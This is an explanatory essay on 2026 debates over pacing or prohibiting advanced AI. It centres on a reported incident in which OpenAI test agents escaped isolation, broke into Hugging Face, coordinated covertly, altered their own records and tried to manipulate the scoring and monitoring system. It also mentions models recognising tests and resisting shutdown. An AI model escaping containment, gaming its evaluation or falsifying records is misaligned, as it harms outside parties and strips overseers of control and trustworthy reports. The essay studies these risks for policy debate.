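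*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced the statement together with a national American poll. Of the respondents, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want both regulation and a race, so the relevant figure is the 64%.

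Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The first condition does make research the way to end the prohibition, but the statement has no test for "broad scientific consensus". About nine in ten researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey did not answer. A government enforcing the prohibition would have to decide whom to ask and how many could dissent. If it required near-unanimity, a few sceptics could keep the prohibition in place forever. If it asked only the companies' scientists, the prohibition might end quickly.

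### Employees ask for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They added that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

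Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign the 2023 call for a pause. This request was easier for people in the industry to support because being able to slow development does not oblige anyone to do so. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

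Much of what the employees want is itself research. For example, the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends using chips to check compliance with limits on training, but those chips still need engineering work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good several of its models were at cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

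OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated on an improvised message board and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI discovered that its own models were the attackers at least a week after the first misbehaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

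According to the first accounts, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that the agents had kept coordinating after they had the answers, Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The agents had turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it. The agents' "aims" here are what their messages and written reasoning were about, whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense.

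The review had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, although its staff had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The reviewers had more than 70,000 messages and files to get through, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra said the reviewers did not believe this agent had deceived them, but had no way to confirm it.

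### Loss of control or bad engineering

Some researchers see the break-in as an early case of AI escaping human control. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to illustrate how misaligned systems could escape their intended environments. They worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to shut down.

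Yann LeCun, who signed the 2015 letter and has since left Meta to found his own company, has "zero" concern about such episodes. In Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, he says the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, in test environments that leaked and were horribly designed.

LeCun has support on the leaks from people who usually disagree with him. In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and several hundred other scientists wrote that some recent incidents were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But it is hard to accept that the agents did what people asked, because OpenAI wanted them to work separately and calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR had also already documented 44 incidents in which agents from multiple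 major developers escaped test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions.

Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and one of Chan's co-authors, told Scientific American that the incident "shows the problem of misspecified goals". His explanation fits the evidence best. An agent rewarded in training for high scores is still pursuing them when it attacks the scoring system, which is partly what LeCun means, but nobody intended it to do that. The agent that steered a boat in circles around a lagoon for points in 2016 had the same fault, but it could act only within the game.

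The two readings lead to different research priorities. If the problem is engineering, funding should go to stronger isolation, verified software, tighter permissions and faster detection. If the problem is the goals agents learn, researchers need to find out how training produces them. METR has proposed letting outsiders run the models involved, search the training data for similar episodes, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that making computer security strong enough to contain agents reliably will probably take years.

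An invented example shows why both kinds of research are worth having. Suppose each of 1,200 agents tries to escape and has a 0.1% chance of finding a hole, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The chance falls to about 11% if engineers make holes ten times harder to find, or if better training leaves only one agent in ten trying to escape. With both improvements, it falls to about 1%. If the next generation of agents is ten times better at finding holes, the engineers' work alone only brings the chance back to 70%.

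Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents were seeking money or lasting freedom. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence that companies cannot yet contain their own models than that a takeover is near.

### Containment standards and a register of incidents

The October letter asks for measures that make sense whichever side is right. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports an early count of 350 signatories from 31 countries, and CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, dated 13 October, reports about 400 from 34. The signatories want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. An international body would set containment standards and keep a register of significant incidents, and the register would eventually become public. The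 signatories consider the companies' voluntary promises insufficient.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, says in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to both AI and security researchers. Another signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, thinks cutting the test environment off from the internet could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. He compares the register to independent investigations of air accidents, which the whole industry learns from. LeCun did not sign, although his own diagnosis implies a need for better containment.

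The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that some security firms want controlled internet access during tests, because nobody can measure what a model can do without realistic conditions. A developer that tests only in isolation may release a model without knowing how it behaves online, where customers will use it. The signatories wrote "initially," which allows for testing in stages, but somebody still has to decide when a model is ready for the next stage.

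### Slowing development to give research time

Chan and colleagues make the most careful argument for pacing. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, whose 2009 panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. The authors think preliminary evidence now suggests that one is possible.

They describe a loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those do more research. Whether it speeds up depends on a quantity they call r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times the power of the automated workforce doubles when the total research effort doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before, so the time it needs changes by a factor of

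2 ÷ 2ʳ

Progress accelerates if r is 1.5, because each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, but slows if r is 0.8, because each takes 15% longer. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

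Several obstacles could hinder an explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may resist automation, and researchers need computing power for experiments. On the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if those experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty. Their case for acting has the same structure as the 2015 insurance argument, but uses measurements instead of anecdotes about Rutherford.

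Automation would speed up safety research too, but safety could still fall behind because AI cannot speed up all of the work. Suppose a company releases a new generation of models every 12 months, and making each one safe takes six months, of which four are computer work and two are human review. If AI makes all the computer work ten times faster, a new generation arrives about every five weeks, but the safety work still takes about ten weeks. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses, which spread by themselves, and vaccines, which people have to manufacture and inject one by one.

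They want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their research, and to consider limits on how fast a system's abilities may grow. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. Amodei made a similar proposal in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Indian news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had described political institutions as slow.

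Pacing has serious drawbacks. It would delay benefits such as new medicines, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except its favourite. Pacing could also slow some of the research it is supposed to help, because many faults become visible only in capable models. The case for pacing is strongest for the shift from human to automated research, when a few extra months might let people review a new system instead of merely watching it.

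### Research and standards at the present pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who also wrote the AI Snake Oil criticism of the 2023 pause letter, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In their view, an invention changes the world only as fast as people adopt it, and hospitals, courts and factories adopt risky technology slowly. A system would have to work reliably on small tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would have many chances to notice a dangerous fault.

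Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can use audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions to control systems that are not perfectly aligned. They want governments to focus on resilience and on funding research that reduces uncertainty about the risks. They oppose restricting who may build advanced AI, because that would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else exposed if one of those companies failed.

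The Hugging Face incident supports their advice better than their forecast. It supports the advice because the safeguards that failed or were missing were monitoring and limited permissions. But the attack came from models under test, including one that OpenAI had not released, so hospitals' and courts' caution in adopting AI offered no protection. AI companies also adopt their own products quickly. By Anthropic's own count, its AI systems did 1% of its AI research autonomously, with people supervising only at a high level, in March 2026 and 26% in August. If these figures are even roughly right, the industry where slow adoption matters most is adopting AI quickly.

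LeCun supports a similar policy for different reasons. According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, he thinks language models lack common sense and any real understanding of the world, so superintelligence built on them is an illusion. He regards the urge to dominate as a product of human evolution that machines would not share, and he wants governments to regulate applications of AI and leave research alone. The article argues in his support that engineers made aircraft, cars and nuclear power safer by building them, learning from failures and improving the design.

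That is how most safety research works, and it is a strong reason not to wait for a perfect theory. But the method works only if people survive each failure and can still change the design afterwards. LeCun's point about dominance also does not answer Russell's coffee example, because a machine can resist shutdown just to finish its task. The agents that tried to alter their own records did not need an urge to dominate anyone either.

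LeCun's political worry is harder to dismiss. He told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Expensive safety rules could shut out small companies and open-weight models, and the leaders of the largest companies are among those asking for rules. Those leaders have a commercial interest in the outcome, as does LeCun, whose new company is developing a rival to language models.

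### Stopping until development is safe

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $250,000 to work on aligning superintelligence. MIRI now has a team devoted to preventing anyone from building superintelligence too soon. Aaron Scher, a member of that team, told TVW that building it with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

MIRI has distrusted testing since 2014. Its argument has since grown stronger because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and because automated safety research could contain errors that nobody notices. Learning from failure also stops working if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to correct the system. In that case, more years of the same kind of research would improve tests for models that people can already control but give little assurance about the first model they can't control.

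*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using current, safe applications. The halt would end once development could proceed without the risks of misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability and misuse. MIRI would therefore have development stop until the research allowed it to resume, whereas supporters of pacing would let it continue under conditions.

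Scher also told TVW that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". He overstates the result, because the survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Even 10% is far from MIRI's own view, and most researchers would need more persuading before they accepted a worldwide halt. A halt would also be hard to enforce, because the AI companies' employees say the tools for checking compliance do not exist.

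Paul Christiano now shares MIRI's alarm. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and helped develop the method that made language models useful, so he knows how they work. He now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

All these people want the research done. MIRI's treaty cannot end without it, LeCun wants machines with built-in guardrails, and Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence about risks. They disagree about how much the chance of success would rise with more time. Nobody has a good way to measure this, so the figures here are invented. Someone who thinks ordinary safeguards will probably hold, or that dangerous systems are remote, might put the chance at 95% now and 97% with five extra years, and would not give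 up much for the difference. A supporter of pacing might say 50% and 80%, and someone at MIRI 5% and 10%.

### What governments and companies have done

The American government has preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety with no formal means of enforcement. TVW reports that developers also let US intelligence agencies examine new models before release, and that President Trump has issued orders limiting regulation by the states. In July a coalition had asked the White House to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI policy leaders urge Trump administration to investigate OpenAI security incident* describes the attack as a "warning shot". The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed OpenAI's management for the attack. His diagnosis is close to LeCun's, but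 he concluded that companies must answer for what their agents do.

Two days before the October letter appeared, the Trump administration stopped blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. The European Union already requires companies to report serious incidents, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would oversee testing and release, and collect incident reports, which is close to what the scientists want. Australia plans to legislate in 2027.

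The October signatories also called for more research on AI safety and containment. In 2015, Musk's $10 million for research came within four days after the open letter, but none of the government measures that CNA, BetaKit and UA.News describe in their coverage of the 2026 letter includes new research money.
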